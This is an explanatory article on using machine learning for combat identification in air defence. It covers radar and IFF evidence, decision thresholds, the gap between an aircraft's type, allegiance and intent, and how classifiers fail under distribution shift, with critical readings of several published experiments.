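# Machine learning for combat identification: training data, false alarms and autonomous air defence

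## How an air-defence system decides what an aircraft is

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, neutral or hostile, reliably enough to decide whether to fire at it. In air defence the object is an aircraft or a missile, and the defenders usually cannot see it. The crew of a missile battery or a warship relies on radar echoes, radio replies and messages from other units, and often has only minutes to decide. It can mistakenly fire on an airliner or an aircraft of its own side, or mistakenly let an attacker through.

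Engineers have used fixed rules to automate parts of this work for decades. Researchers now want to automate more of it with machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from labelled examples. How well that works depends heavily on what the examples contain, and following a single radar contact through the system helps show why.

### From an echo to a decision to fire

The standard American account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the doctrine that the US armed forces share for defence against aircraft and missiles. It defines combat identification as characterizing a detected object accurately enough "to support an engagement decision". The standard of proof therefore depends on the decision, and evidence good enough to send a fighter to investigate may be far too weak to justify launching a missile. The Joint Chiefs reissued the publication in April 2023, and the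 U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists only one changed verb in the definition.

When a coastal radar picks up an echo from 150 kilometres away, this detection gives only a direction, a distance and perhaps a speed towards or away from the radar. A flock of birds or a patch of rain can also produce a detection. As more echoes arrive, a computer or an operator judges whether they belong with the first. If they do, the system opens a *track*, the record of one object's position and motion over time, and gives it a common label so that other units can refer to the same object. The track adds speed, heading, altitude and a history. Tracking can also introduce errors, by merging two aircraft that fly close together into one track or splitting one aircraft into two tracks.

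Classification then assigns the object to a kind, such as airliner, fighter, helicopter or cruise missile, and identification assigns it to a side. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) lists the two separately among the 28 functions of a naval engagement, which run from first detection to the assessment afterwards. "Classify" is the sixth, "identify" the seventh and the attack the 23rd. Between identification and attack, the crew has to judge how urgent the threat is, work out how much time remains, choose a response and check the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may shoot. In practice, the functions overlap and recur, and a later radar echo can change an earlier classification or identification.

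The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a logic tree called the ID matrix, which sorts each track into a category such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Whether a unit may fire on an unknown aircraft depends on the standing order in force. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, including unknowns. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order.

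Firing on a track that has been labelled hostile still requires a separate decision. US doctrine separates the authority to commit, which covers preparations such as pointing a battery at the track, from the authority to engage. Even a unit that holds both must decide to engage as a distinct step.

Some weapon systems can assign the identity label without an operator. The Joint Chiefs give as examples Aegis warships and Patriot, the missile system whose batteries shot down friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003. They say automatic identification is fast and reduces workload when the sky is crowded, but can also lead to fire on friends or civilians, or accidentally protect the enemy. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) urges "great caution" with autonomous combat identification in defensive operations. The mode in which the crew runs the weapon determines whether an automatic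 label can lead directly to a launch.

### Where the evidence comes from

US doctrine distinguishes positive identification, based on signals or physical signs from the aircraft itself, from procedural identification, based on whether the aircraft follows the rules of the airspace.

The best-known positive method is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. A ground station, ship or aircraft transmits a coded radio query, and a device called a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Despite its name, IFF cannot identify a foe, because friendly and neutral aircraft may also fail to reply. A friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed, or the pilot may have switched it off or loaded yesterday's code. The airframe may block the antenna during a turn, or the equipment that sends the query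 may be faulty. A neutral airliner carries a civil transponder, which cannot reply to an encrypted military query.

According to the Joint Chiefs, many of the small drones that US and allied forces fly look similar or identical to hostile ones and have no IFF, so they cannot reply when interrogated. The more often friendly and neutral aircraft fail to reply, the less a missing reply should count against an aircraft, but a crew may not know how often this happens. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for the US services, covers situations that could hinder the use of Mode 4, the encrypted military IFF mode of the time.

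Flight plans and airspace rules supply the procedural evidence. Planners assign friendly aircraft to corridors, altitudes, headings and times. An aircraft that keeps to them counts as friendly, and one that doesn't may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. The system can therefore mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one because the pilot left the corridor to avoid a storm or the flight plan never reached the battery. It can also accept an intruder as friendly if the intruder happens to fly down the corridor.

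Data links let friendly aircraft report their own position and identity. They help only to the extent that messages arrive and every unit's equipment interprets them the same way, and the Joint Chiefs caution that participants may not all see the same identity information. Civil aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B. *Machine Learning Support for Radar-Based Surveillance Systems* (2021) describes recorded broadcasts with duplicates, missing fields and delays that make an aircraft appear to jump backwards along its path. It suggests that cleaning such data may be the hardest part of preparing it for machine learning. ADS-B broadcasts are also unencrypted, so they don't prove who sent them.

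A radar needs no cooperation from the aircraft. The simplest things to compute from its measurements are *kinematic features*, quantities such as speed, altitude, climb rate and change of heading. Speed comes partly from the Doppler effect, the change in radio frequency when an echo returns from a moving object:

f = −2V / λ

Here V is the speed away from the radar and λ the radar's wavelength. For an aircraft approaching at 250 metres per second and a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the shift is 5,000 hertz. An aircraft crossing at right angles to the beam produces almost no shift, however fast it flies, so the system must work out its speed from successive positions.

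To classify aircraft, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, cut a track into short stretches and record position, velocity, acceleration, turn rate and radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the aircraft reflects radar. For two of their three classifiers, they then reduce each feature to eleven statistics, including the mean, range and standard deviation.

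Kinematic features cannot always separate types of aircraft, because different types can fly alike. Bhutia and colleagues point out that a bomber and an airliner have comparable speeds and manoeuvres, and even their radar cross-sections fall in similar ranges. Their program can therefore give a pair of types as its answer. Suppose a classifier assigns a belief of 0.45 to "bomber" and 0.35 to "airliner". The program divides the difference, 0.10, by the sum, 0.80, to get 0.125. It leaves that fraction of each belief in place and moves the remaining 0.70 to "bomber or airliner". The closer the two figures, the more of the belief moves to the pair. Kinematic features also take time to collect, since a track has to exist first, and a pilot can change them at will. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) rates them as less than robust signatures.

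Radar signatures depend more on the aircraft's build. A radar that transmits over a wide band of frequencies can divide the echo into thin slices of distance. With a bandwidth of 150 megahertz, each slice is one metre deep, so an aircraft 40 metres long, seen nose-on, spreads over about 40 slices. The result is a *range profile*, a row of peaks from parts such as the nose, engine intakes and tail. The radar's computer compares features like these with those stored in a database. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) describes this basic method for radar classification generally. But the profile changes as the aircraft turns, and loads hung under the wings can alter it. The database may also lack that type of aircraft.

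*Engine modulation* is a regular flicker that the rotating blades of a jet engine add to the radar echo. Its frequencies depend on how fast the engine turns and how many blades it has, so measuring them narrows down the possible engines and therefore the possible aircraft. The radar can measure the flicker only when its beam reaches the blades, mostly when it views the aircraft from near the front or rear. Two aircraft types with the same engine also produce much the same flicker.

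A person can easily check a camera image, and a clear one may even show national markings, but distance, cloud and darkness hide much of this detail. Bhutia and colleagues chose kinematic data over images, citing sensor limits, obstructed views and the difficulty of generating realistic training images.

### Rules written by engineers and classifiers trained on examples

The system has to combine all this evidence into one label. The older method is to use a fixed rule. For example, an engineer might write a rule that labels an aircraft hostile if it gives no IFF reply, is outside every corridor and is descending fast towards the base. Anyone can read the rule, argue about it and trace a wrong label back to the line that produced it. But the system applies the rule just as strictly in cases the engineer did not foresee, where the label may be wrong.

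A *classifier* here is a program trained on labelled examples. Its developers collect many tracks whose correct labels they know, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Training sets the boundary between hostile and friendly from these examples, without anyone writing it down, so a classifier can use combinations of features too intricate for a person to specify. But for tracks unlike any of the examples, nobody has decided what the output should be.

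Johnson and colleagues cite John Launchbury of DARPA, the US military's research agency, who says that rule-based systems could reason but not learn or generalize, while statistical learning can perceive and learn but has limited ability to reason or generalize. Bhutia and colleagues combine the two, using trained classifiers for the type of aircraft and hand-written rules for its intent. Trained combat identification dates back to at least 2017, when Mooren described a program that learned to identify aircraft and checked its answers against established truths in *Reinforcement learning applications to combat identification*. She presented it as a proof of concept of limited scope.

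The examples used to adjust the classifier form the *training set*. Developers keep back a separate *test set* and count the classifier's errors on it to find out whether it has learned anything beyond the training examples. The two sets must be strictly separate. If a developer cuts one long flight into short segments and puts some in each set, the test set will contain near-copies of the training data and the classifier's score will be too high. Faulty data can also inflate the score. *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* (2024) calls accuracies of up to 99% on one noisy collection of aircraft images a false promise.

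A classifier usually produces a score, and a *decision threshold* determines how the aircraft is labelled. In an invented example, the classifier scores ten aircraft from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely hostile.

| Aircraft | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber | hostile | 0.95 |
| Fighter | hostile | 0.90 |
| Fighter | hostile | 0.70 |
| Small drone | hostile | 0.40 |
| Fighter with a dead transponder | friendly | 0.75 |
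| Small drone without IFF | friendly | 0.55 |
| Tanker | friendly | 0.30 |
| Transport | friendly | 0.20 |
| Airliner | neutral | 0.10 |
| Airliner | neutral | 0.05 |

If the system declares every aircraft with a score of 0.60 or more hostile, the results fall into four boxes.

| | Declared hostile | Not declared hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Actually hostile** | 3 (correct) | 1 (missed hostile) |
| **Actually friendly or neutral** | 1 (false hostile) | 5 (correct) |

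The system labels the friendly fighter with the dead transponder as hostile (a *false hostile*) and fails to label the small drone as hostile (a *missed hostile*). The other eight of its ten classifications are correct, so its accuracy is 80%.

Raising the threshold to 0.80 keeps the friendly fighter from being declared hostile, but the system then misses a hostile fighter as well as the drone. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all four attackers but declares two friendly aircraft hostile. Accuracy is 80% in every case, so that figure alone doesn't show what a commander most needs to know, whether the errors endanger friendly aircraft or let attackers through. Choosing a threshold is a judgement about harm, and the Joint Chiefs leave that kind of judgement to the commander. They write that under a mass attack it may be necessary to accept weaker identification and more risk of friendly fire so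 that fewer attackers get through.

Ten aircraft are enough to explain the table but far too few for reliable measurements. Because only six are friendly or neutral, mistakenly declaring one more of them hostile would raise the share declared hostile by 17 percentage points.

### What brittleness means

*Brittleness* is a sharp loss of accuracy when conditions fall outside the range covered in training. For example, a classifier trained and tested on tracks from a flat coast might get 95 verdicts in 100 right. If the army then moves it to a mountain valley, where ridges interrupt the radar's view and break the tracks into fragments, it might get only 60 right. Accuracy falls because the training set contained nothing like these fragments, even though the radar works as designed and nobody is trying to fool it.

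The five mistakes in 100 on the coast were *ordinary error*. Testing revealed them in advance, so a commander could plan around them. The coastal test did not reveal the collapse in the valley, because the test tracks came from the same coast as the training data.

In an *equipment failure*, the classifier receives bad evidence, as when a friendly aircraft does not reply because its transponder has failed. The first remedy is to repair the transponder, but developers can also include failed transponders in the training data so that the classifier gives less weight to a missing reply. In a *deliberate attack*, an opponent chooses what the sensors will detect to make the system misidentify an aircraft. These errors do not occur at a steady rate, because the opponent will repeat whatever worked.

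Equipment faults, enemy action and brittleness can overlap in real cases. A damaged radar may produce tracks unlike any in the training set, and an opponent may look for conditions that the developers never covered. Fixed rules can be similarly brittle in situations their writers did not anticipate. To isolate brittleness in a trained classifier, testers can give it accurate data from working sensors, with no deception, recorded under conditions absent from its training. A steep fall in accuracy on this data cannot be due to an equipment fault or an enemy.

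## Aircraft type, allegiance and intent are different things to predict

A classifier learns only the labels that its developers attach to the training tracks, and in combat identification they can easily attach the wrong ones. An aircraft's *type* is the kind of machine it is, and its *allegiance* is the side that operates it. Its *intent* is what the crew or drone operator is trying to do, such as bomb a base, pass by or land.

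A defender can judge an aircraft hostile because of its allegiance or its intent. In open war, a defender may treat an enemy bomber as hostile because of who operates it, whatever the crew is doing that day. An airliner can become hostile through intent alone, as happened on 11 September 2001, when hijackers seized four airliners that belonged to US airlines.

An aircraft's type hardly ever changes, and anyone with the registration or a good photograph can check it. Its allegiance changes when another force captures it or its crew defects. Intent can change within a minute, and no sensor measures it. Developers who want tracks labelled by intent have to infer it from what the aircraft did next, or write a rule to approximate it.

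### Cases that pull the labels apart

Russia and Ukraine have both flown the Su-27 fighter since the Soviet Union broke up. A Ukrainian battery's radar could recognize the type perfectly and still not distinguish Russian jets from Ukrainian ones, because both have the same airframe and engines and nearly the same performance.

A captured aircraft is worse, because its type suggests the wrong side. The German air force flew captured American B-17 bombers in the Second World War. A classifier trained on tracks in which every B-17 was American would have misidentified these aircraft as American.

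When an airliner leaves its route, its type and allegiance stay the same. The pilot is probably avoiding a storm or has made a navigation error, but very occasionally someone has taken over the cockpit. The first minutes of the track may look alike in all three cases.

A friendly jet returning with battle damage may have lost its radio and transponder, and its pilot may ignore the assigned corridor and fly straight for the runway. A classifier can identify the jet's type correctly but still lack evidence that it is friendly, and the jet's heading is also consistent with an attack on the base.

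Crews often know the allegiance of such an aircraft because they followed it from take-off. That knowledge is attached to the track, so it is lost if the track breaks and the system opens a new one for the same aircraft. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, calls this a loss of "custody" and names sparse evidence as one of its causes.

### The naval track experiments

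An experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, was designed to support combat identification using only kinematic features. Zhao (2019), in *Demonstrating a Tactical Server Concept Leveraging Big Data, Deep Analytics, Machine Learning*, used real ADS-B broadcasts from June 2016, with 1.3 million tracks from four days for training and 340,000 from the following day for testing. Each track had 15 features: its duration, average altitude and average speed, and various averages and totals of the changes in altitude, speed and heading. Some totals ignore direction, so left and right turns add up instead of cancelling out.

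Six methods learned to score how likely each track was to be a commercial flight. Zhao ranked the test tracks by score, split the ranking at the midpoint and counted the commercial flights in each half. The last column here is calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Commercial flights in top half | Commercial flights in bottom half | Share of all non-commercial tracks that fell in bottom half |
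|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.44% | 96.59% | 86% |
| Decision tree | 99.32% | 96.71% | 83% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 99.32% | 96.71% | 83% |
| Random forest | 99.27% | 96.77% | 82% |
| Soar-RL | 99.23% | 96.81% | 81% |
| Naive Bayes | 99.03% | 97.02% | 75% |

A figure like 99.32% is less impressive than it looks because about 98% of the test tracks were commercial. A program that called every track commercial would be right about 98% of the time.

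Each half of the decision tree's results holds 170,000 tracks. About 1,160 tracks in the top half (0.68%) and 5,590 in the bottom half (3.29%) were not commercial. The tree therefore placed 83% of the roughly 6,750 non-commercial tracks in the bottom half, compared with the 50% expected by chance, which shows that the features carry information. But the bottom half also holds about 164,400 commercial flights, so a track picked from it at random is still commercial about 29 times in 30.

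The figures for each of the six methods imply a total between 6,715 and 6,750 non-commercial tracks. Rounding can explain the differences, so this reading fits the whole table.

Zhao reports results only for the top and bottom halves of the ranking, which makes it hard to tell how good the methods are. Even a perfect ranking would leave the bottom half only 4% non-commercial, because it holds 170,000 tracks and only 6,750 tracks in total are non-commercial. A commander would want to know whether most of the few thousand lowest-scoring tracks were non-commercial.

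Zhao concludes that the demonstration shows that classifying aircraft as military or not is feasible, but the methods learned to classify them as commercial or not, and private planes and police aircraft may not be commercial either. The label also doesn't separate friendly military aircraft from hostile ones. Zhao lists adversarial tracks among the data that later work could add.

Dästner (2021) trained a classifier to predict directly whether an aircraft was military or civil, using ADS-B data in which the provider had flagged military aircraft. Military aircraft made up only 1% to 3% of the data, depending on the day. A classifier can score well on such data by ignoring the rare class, so Dästner repeated the military examples in training, a method called oversampling. The classifier then got 60% to 70% of each class right. Adding a map of where military aircraft usually fly made the results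 more stable.

Much of the wide gap between that figure and 99% comes from how the results are counted. If Zhao's bottom half is treated as predicted "non-commercial", the decision tree gets 83% of the non-commercial tracks right but only 51% of the commercial ones, an average of 67%. A better threshold might raise that average, and the labels differ, so I wouldn't rank the methods by these numbers.

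 Neither experiment tested whether a track was friendly or hostile.

Soar-RL, the method that Zhao favours, builds on a rule-based reasoning program from the University of Michigan. Training adjusts the weight given to each rule, engineers can add rules, and an operator can see which rule produced a verdict. Zhao, Kendall and Schwamm (2021), in *Design, Demonstration, and Proof of Concept Using the Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XAI)*, ran it on tracks that Aegis ships recorded during RIMPAC, a multinational naval exercise near Hawaii in August 2020. They adapted the prototype to the classified data within a few weeks and connected it to a tactical display, where it raised alerts about anomalies, each with a confidence level and a reason, such as that the object was flying low and slowly.

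Zhao and colleagues don't report the number of tracks, the accuracy or the false alarm rate. The trial therefore shows that the software could run on ships' data and display the reasons for its alerts, but not how often the alerts were right. An anomaly alert also isn't an identification. For example, low, slow flight may be rare in the model's training data but normal for a helicopter returning to its own ship.

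### Classi-Fly: learning an aircraft's job from many flights

armasuisse, the research agency of the Swiss Armed Forces, developed a program that sorts aircraft by movement alone. Strohmeier, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Classi-Fly*, tested it on 6,014 real aircraft in eight categories: business jets, airliners, small utility aircraft, police surveillance aircraft, and military fighters, tankers, trainers and transports.

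More than half of the aircraft in this collection, 3,171, were military, but few of the flights were by fighters. The 921 fighters made 6,918 of the 182,325 flights. They averaged between seven and eight flights each, while the airliners averaged almost 49.

The program describes each aircraft by 12 features, including flight duration, the area covered, altitude, speed, climb rate and several kinds of acceleration. For each feature, it divides the values seen in ordinary air traffic into ten bands, then records what share of the aircraft's values falls into each band. Most of an airliner's heading changes fall into the lowest band, because it flies straight for most of the trip. A fighter has an unusually large share of its accelerations in the extreme bands.

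These shares are of little use until the program has data from several flights by the same aircraft, which it links through the fixed address that the aircraft's transponder transmits. Accuracy was 61% with no minimum number of flights per aircraft, over 80% with a minimum of five, over 85% with 30 and 88.1% with 50. The last of these is the source of the headline figure of "over 88%". Strohmeier and colleagues required 30 flights for the main comparison, in which the best method was 86.7% accurate on aircraft kept out of training. That requirement excluded most of the fighters, because their 6,918 flights could include at most 230 aircraft with 30 flights each.

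A missile crew usually has data from only part of one flight. The 61% figure is the closest published match to that situation, but it still includes aircraft with dozens of recorded flights.

OpenSky, the volunteer receiver network behind the Classi-Fly data, recorded 87,000 aircraft in all of January 2018, so the 340,000 tracks in Zhao's single test day can hardly all be separate flights. Many are probably pieces of the same flight, in which case the test contained far fewer than 340,000 independent examples.

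Classi-Fly's categories combine aircraft type with use. A Cessna 182 can count as a small utility aircraft or a surveillance aircraft, depending on how its operator uses it, and the program has to distinguish the two by how they fly. In a test on 1,066 aircraft missing from public databases, it classified 316 as airliners with high confidence, and a manual check confirmed 305 of them. It also labelled 74 as surveillance aircraft. One of these had circled over small areas of Croatia on seven flights, and Strohmeier and colleagues speculate that the missions were military or anti-terrorist.

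This is the closest Classi-Fly comes to predicting intent, and it only captures how an aircraft usually flies. An aircraft that circles on most days may be flying to a workshop today. Classi-Fly does not predict allegiance at all. Its fighter category consists mainly of Eurofighters, Tornados, F-15s and F-16s, which several air forces fly, and it gives them all the same label.

### An intent label made from a rule

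Bhutia and colleagues predict what they call intent. All their data are simulated, because they found no public collection of combat tracks. For each of eight aircraft types, they generated 500 encounters with a single defending aircraft, then cut each 20-second encounter into one-second pieces.

For type, the best single classifier reached 81% and the full method 88%. The simulation gives bombers and airliners the same turning limits and the same speed range, 75 to 105 metres per second, which is less than half an airliner's usual cruising speed. Part of the difficulty of telling them apart therefore comes from the simulation. When Bhutia and colleagues score whole trajectories, they accept any answer that contains the true type, so "bomber or airliner" counts as correct for both. If the 88% was scored this way, it overstates how often the program can separate a bomber from an airliner.

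The intent labels come from a rule. A target counts as attacking if it is getting closer and pointing at the defending aircraft, with an extra condition on its heading when it approaches from behind. The rule then combines this geometry with a threat level that depends on the target's type.

| Type of target | Attacking geometry | No attacking geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber, air-to-air missile, multi-role fighter | hostile | suspicious |
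| Military helicopter, small drone | hostile or suspicious (the definitions overlap) | non-hostile |
| Airliner, civilian helicopter, small civilian aircraft | suspicious | non-hostile |

There is no label for friendly aircraft and no IFF input. A multi-role fighter can therefore only be labelled hostile or suspicious, whoever flies it. A friendly fighter closing on the defender to join formation would meet the definition of hostile.

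The program matches these labels 93% of the time. Its inputs are the estimated threat level and the share of each second in which the target met the attack conditions. The labels are built from the same two quantities, so a high score is to be expected, and an ordinary decision tree also scores 93%. The figure measures how well the program reproduces the labelling rule when its estimate of the aircraft type is imperfect, not how well it predicts anyone's actual intent.

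Random noise in the inputs reduced accuracy more for intent than for type. At a moderate noise level, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 87.2% for intent and from 87.5% to 85.9% for type. In one simulated engagement, the program labelled a fighter suspicious, then hostile as it turned towards the defender, then suspicious again as it turned away. These labels sensibly describe the geometry at each moment, but the pilot may have had the same plan throughout. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not model deceptive behaviour.

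Earlier studies of intent have used their own simulated battles and label definitions, so their accuracies can't be compared with this study's.

| Study | Data | What the label records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | real, 340,000 test tracks | commercial or not | 75–86% of non-commercial tracks in the bottom half |
| Dästner | real, 1–3% military | military or civil | 60–70% of each class right |
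| Strohmeier and colleagues | real, 6,014 aircraft over many flights | type and usual job | 86.7% with at least 30 flights |
| Bhutia and colleagues | simulated, 4,000 trajectories | type | 88% |
| Bhutia and colleagues | the same | type combined with attack geometry | 93% |

### From "it is a fighter" to "it is hostile"

If a classifier labels an approaching aircraft "Su-27", a crew has to accept several further claims before concluding that the aircraft is hostile and about to attack.

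1. *The label is correct.* This is the claim that the experiments test, and they support it under favourable conditions: many flights per aircraft, or simulated tracks of types that the program already knows.

2. *Only the enemy flies this type here.* Sometimes that's true, and then recognizing the type does settle the allegiance. It fails when both sides fly the type, when an ally brings its own, or when someone has captured one. If 24 of the 30 Su-27s in the area are friendly, a perfectly recognized Su-27 is still friendly four times out of five. More training on type won't change this, because the missing fact is who operates the aircraft.

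3. *An enemy aircraft is there to attack.* The pilot may be defecting, heading home or patrolling on the enemy's own side of the line. The rules of engagement may allow fire at an enemy aircraft anyway, but that permission comes from the orders in force, and the classifier has learned nothing about the pilot's purpose.

4. *The flight path confirms the attack.* A fast, direct approach fits an attack, and it also fits the damaged friendly jet making for its runway. The path is useful evidence only to the extent that attackers fly this way more often than everyone else in that airspace.

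Aircraft type is better evidence that an aircraft is harmless than that it is hostile. If the classifier correctly recognizes an airliner, the crew has a strong reason to hold fire, because airliners are very rarely used in attacks. Strohmeier and colleagues mention Iran's shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020 as an example of when telling a commercial aircraft from a threat can matter. Type recognition could help in such a case even if the crew didn't know the aircraft's intent, provided it worked on the few minutes of track available.

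To establish allegiance, a crew needs evidence such as an encrypted IFF reply, a flight plan or an unbroken track from a known airfield. Farrell argues that an automated system must convey its uncertainty and its ignorance to its users. For the Su-27, a display that followed this advice would show 95% confidence in the type and indicate that there was no evidence about allegiance. If it showed "hostile, 95%" instead, the crew would mistake the classifier's confidence in the aircraft's type for confidence that the aircraft was hostile.

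## Why the training data must be varied as well as numerous

Aircraft type is the easiest of the three labels to check, but even a type classifier's accuracy depends on how closely its training examples match what the sensors later pick up. *Coverage* is the extent to which the training data include the aircraft, sensors, behaviour and conditions present when the classifier is used. Millions of examples can still provide poor coverage if they all come from one radar on one stretch of coast.

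### One aircraft, many signatures

An aircraft's radar echo changes with the direction from which the radar views it. Suppose an aircraft with a 40-metre wingspan flies straight at a radar whose range profile has slices one metre deep. If the aircraft turns by three degrees, one wingtip moves about a metre closer to the radar and the other about a metre further away, so both wingtip echoes move into different slices.

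Fuel tanks, bombs and missiles under the wings add their own echoes, and their weight and drag change how the aircraft climbs and accelerates. The sensor matters just as much. A radar with a tenth of the bandwidth has slices ten metres deep instead of one, so a 40-metre aircraft spans four slices instead of 40.

Weather affects both the echo and the track. Rain weakens the echo and adds echoes of its own. An aircraft with an airspeed of 200 metres per second moves over the ground at 150 metres per second against a strong headwind and at 250 with the same wind behind it. When an aircraft flies low, the radar also receives *clutter*, unwanted echoes from hills, waves or wind turbines, and part of the aircraft's echo reaches the radar after reflecting off the ground or sea.

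These factors multiply. Suppose a developer wants examples of every combination in this invented list.

| Factor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Aircraft types | 30 |
| Bearings, one every 10 degrees | 36 |
| Elevations | 9 |
| Loads under the wings | 4 |
| Radar modes | 5 |

That makes 30 × 36 × 9 × 4 × 5 = 194,400 combinations. With 50 examples of each, to capture noise and small differences between airframes, the training set needs 9.72 million examples. Covering three kinds of weather would raise that to about 29 million.

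In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for radar images of military vehicles and call it a "combinatorial explosion". They conclude that nobody can measure enough real examples.

A radar recording one example per second could collect 9.72 million in under four months. It would be harder to fly all 30 types past it in every configuration, including the types that belong to the enemy.

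### What interpolation can fill in

A classifier may not need an example in every cell, because training fits a function that also gives answers between the examples. A classifier that has learned a fighter's signature at bearings of 20 and 40 degrees may well recognize it at 30. If the left and right sides of an aircraft reflect radar alike, 19 bearings are enough instead of 36, and the count drops to 102,600. The full count is therefore a measure of how much can vary, and a developer may need far fewer examples.

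The number of distinct examples in a set of images depends on how quickly the target's signature changes with viewing angle. Camus and colleagues simulated ten vehicles at 720 bearings, half a degree apart, and at three elevations only one degree apart, which gives 21,600 images.

Interpolation also needs examples on both sides of the gap. If the training data stop at an elevation of 20 degrees, the classifier has no examples to constrain its answer for an aircraft at 60 degrees. Some cases do not lie between known examples at all. Blending the signatures of two known aircraft types does not reliably give the signature of a third, and blending known examples is no more reliable for a new radar mode or a jet flying with half its tail missing. How a classifier handles types it has never seen is a separate problem.

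An experiment on satellite images shows that interpolation can fail badly even with neighbouring examples on both sides. *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (Pulella, Sica and colleagues, 2024) used 60 radar images of five airports, taken between 2015 and 2019. The images came from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines many echoes from a moving antenna into a picture. Experienced analysts labelled the parked aircraft, of which 1,614 belonged to the four most common types.

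Pulella and colleagues trained neural networks to recognize one of these types among other aircraft and background. They first split the images at random, so the training and test sets contained similar conditions. They then left one condition out of training and tested on it. For two of the networks, the table gives the share of aircraft of that type that each found.

| Condition kept out of training | Simple network: random split → new condition | InceptionV3, a larger network: random split → new condition |
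|---|---|---|
| One airport | 97% → 72% | 98% → 85% |
| One range of viewing angles | 100% → 45% | 99% → 66% |
| Winter, mostly with snow | 100% → 51% | 99% → 53% |

Only the viewing-angle test bears on interpolation. The new images at the airport had an angle of about 43 degrees, which lay between the angles of about 31 and 52 degrees found in the training set. The simple network still missed more than half of the aircraft. The training set had only three images at 52 degrees, so the network might have done better with a denser set.

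The tests are small. The percentages are consistent with totals of 95 aircraft for the new airport, 74 for the new angle and 51 for winter. In one comparison, where InceptionV3 had to separate all four types, average accuracy per class was actually higher at the new angle (95%) than on the random split (82%), but some of those types had only a handful of aircraft in the test.

Snow caused trouble because it reflects radar about as brightly as the aircraft's tail and fuselage. Pulella and colleagues suspect that the trouble at the new airport arose because the network had learned to recognize parking spots instead of aircraft, since aircraft of one type often park in the same places. This would also inflate the scores on the random split, because the same spots appear in both the training and test sets.

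Overall accuracy reflected little of the drop in performance. It stayed between 92% and 98% in all six tests under new conditions, because most of the test pictures contained no aircraft of the type in question.

Aircraft in flight don't have parking spots or snow around them, so these percentages don't apply to air defence. But a track classifier could learn a similar shortcut. If every hostile track in its training set came from one exercise area, it could learn to recognise the area and still score well on other tracks from the same exercise.

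### Why a thousand new tracks can be worth more than a million old ones

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. The new data may come from different sensors or aircraft, or from the same ones in different proportions. The meaning of the evidence can also change. For example, if an air force switches off its transponders, a missing reply no longer suggests that an aircraft isn't one of its own.

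A classifier's overall error rate is an average over the conditions it meets:

overall error = sum of (share of cases in a condition × error rate in that condition)

Suppose a hypothetical air defence battery gets 80% of its tracks from an old radar and 20% from a new one, but its classifier was trained only on the old radar's tracks. If the classifier gets 5% of the old radar's tracks wrong and 40% of the new radar's, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

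Suppose the developers add a million more tracks from the old radar. Even if these remove every remaining error on that radar, which is very unlikely, overall error falls only to 8%. If they instead add a thousand tracks from the new radar and this cuts the error rate on that radar from 40% to 15%, overall error falls to 7%.

The million tracks may also contain much less information than their number suggests if many are pieces of the same flights. For estimating an average, statisticians discount such a sample with this formula:

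effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of pieces, m is the number from each flight and r is the correlation between pieces of the same flight. A million pieces from 1,000 flights, with a correlation of 0.9, are equivalent to about 1,110 independent ones. Training a classifier is more complicated than estimating an average, but the same limit applies, because the thousandth piece of a level cruise adds almost nothing to the first 999.

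Data from new operations adds variety, as data from new sensors does. From a thousand tracks of friendly jets flying low to avoid enemy missiles, a classifier may learn something that it could not learn from any number of peacetime training flights. More of the same data is still useful if the classifier will work in the same conditions, or if the extra tracks happen to include rare events.

The returns from adding training images can diminish quickly. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles and tested them on real ones. Accuracy was 86% with 21,600 training images and 87% with 648,000, thirty times as many. The gain was small even though the extra images varied the ground surface, with each set of 30 showing the same vehicle and view.

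### Two tests with a change of sensor

The best-known military example of such a failure is a US Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news article, reported his account. The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent" when it received data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles.

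The 90% in the headline was the confidence the program reported, not a success rate measured under the new conditions. An operator who relied on it would have trusted a program that was wrong three times out of four, an error rate Simpson blamed on the training data.

The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change reduced accuracy. Simpson did not give the number of trials or the exact accuracy under the original conditions. The targets were missiles, not aircraft in flight, and the accuracy of a 2021 program can't be used to estimate that of current ones. The test is still useful as a clear example of a large change in conditions that the program's confidence did not reflect.

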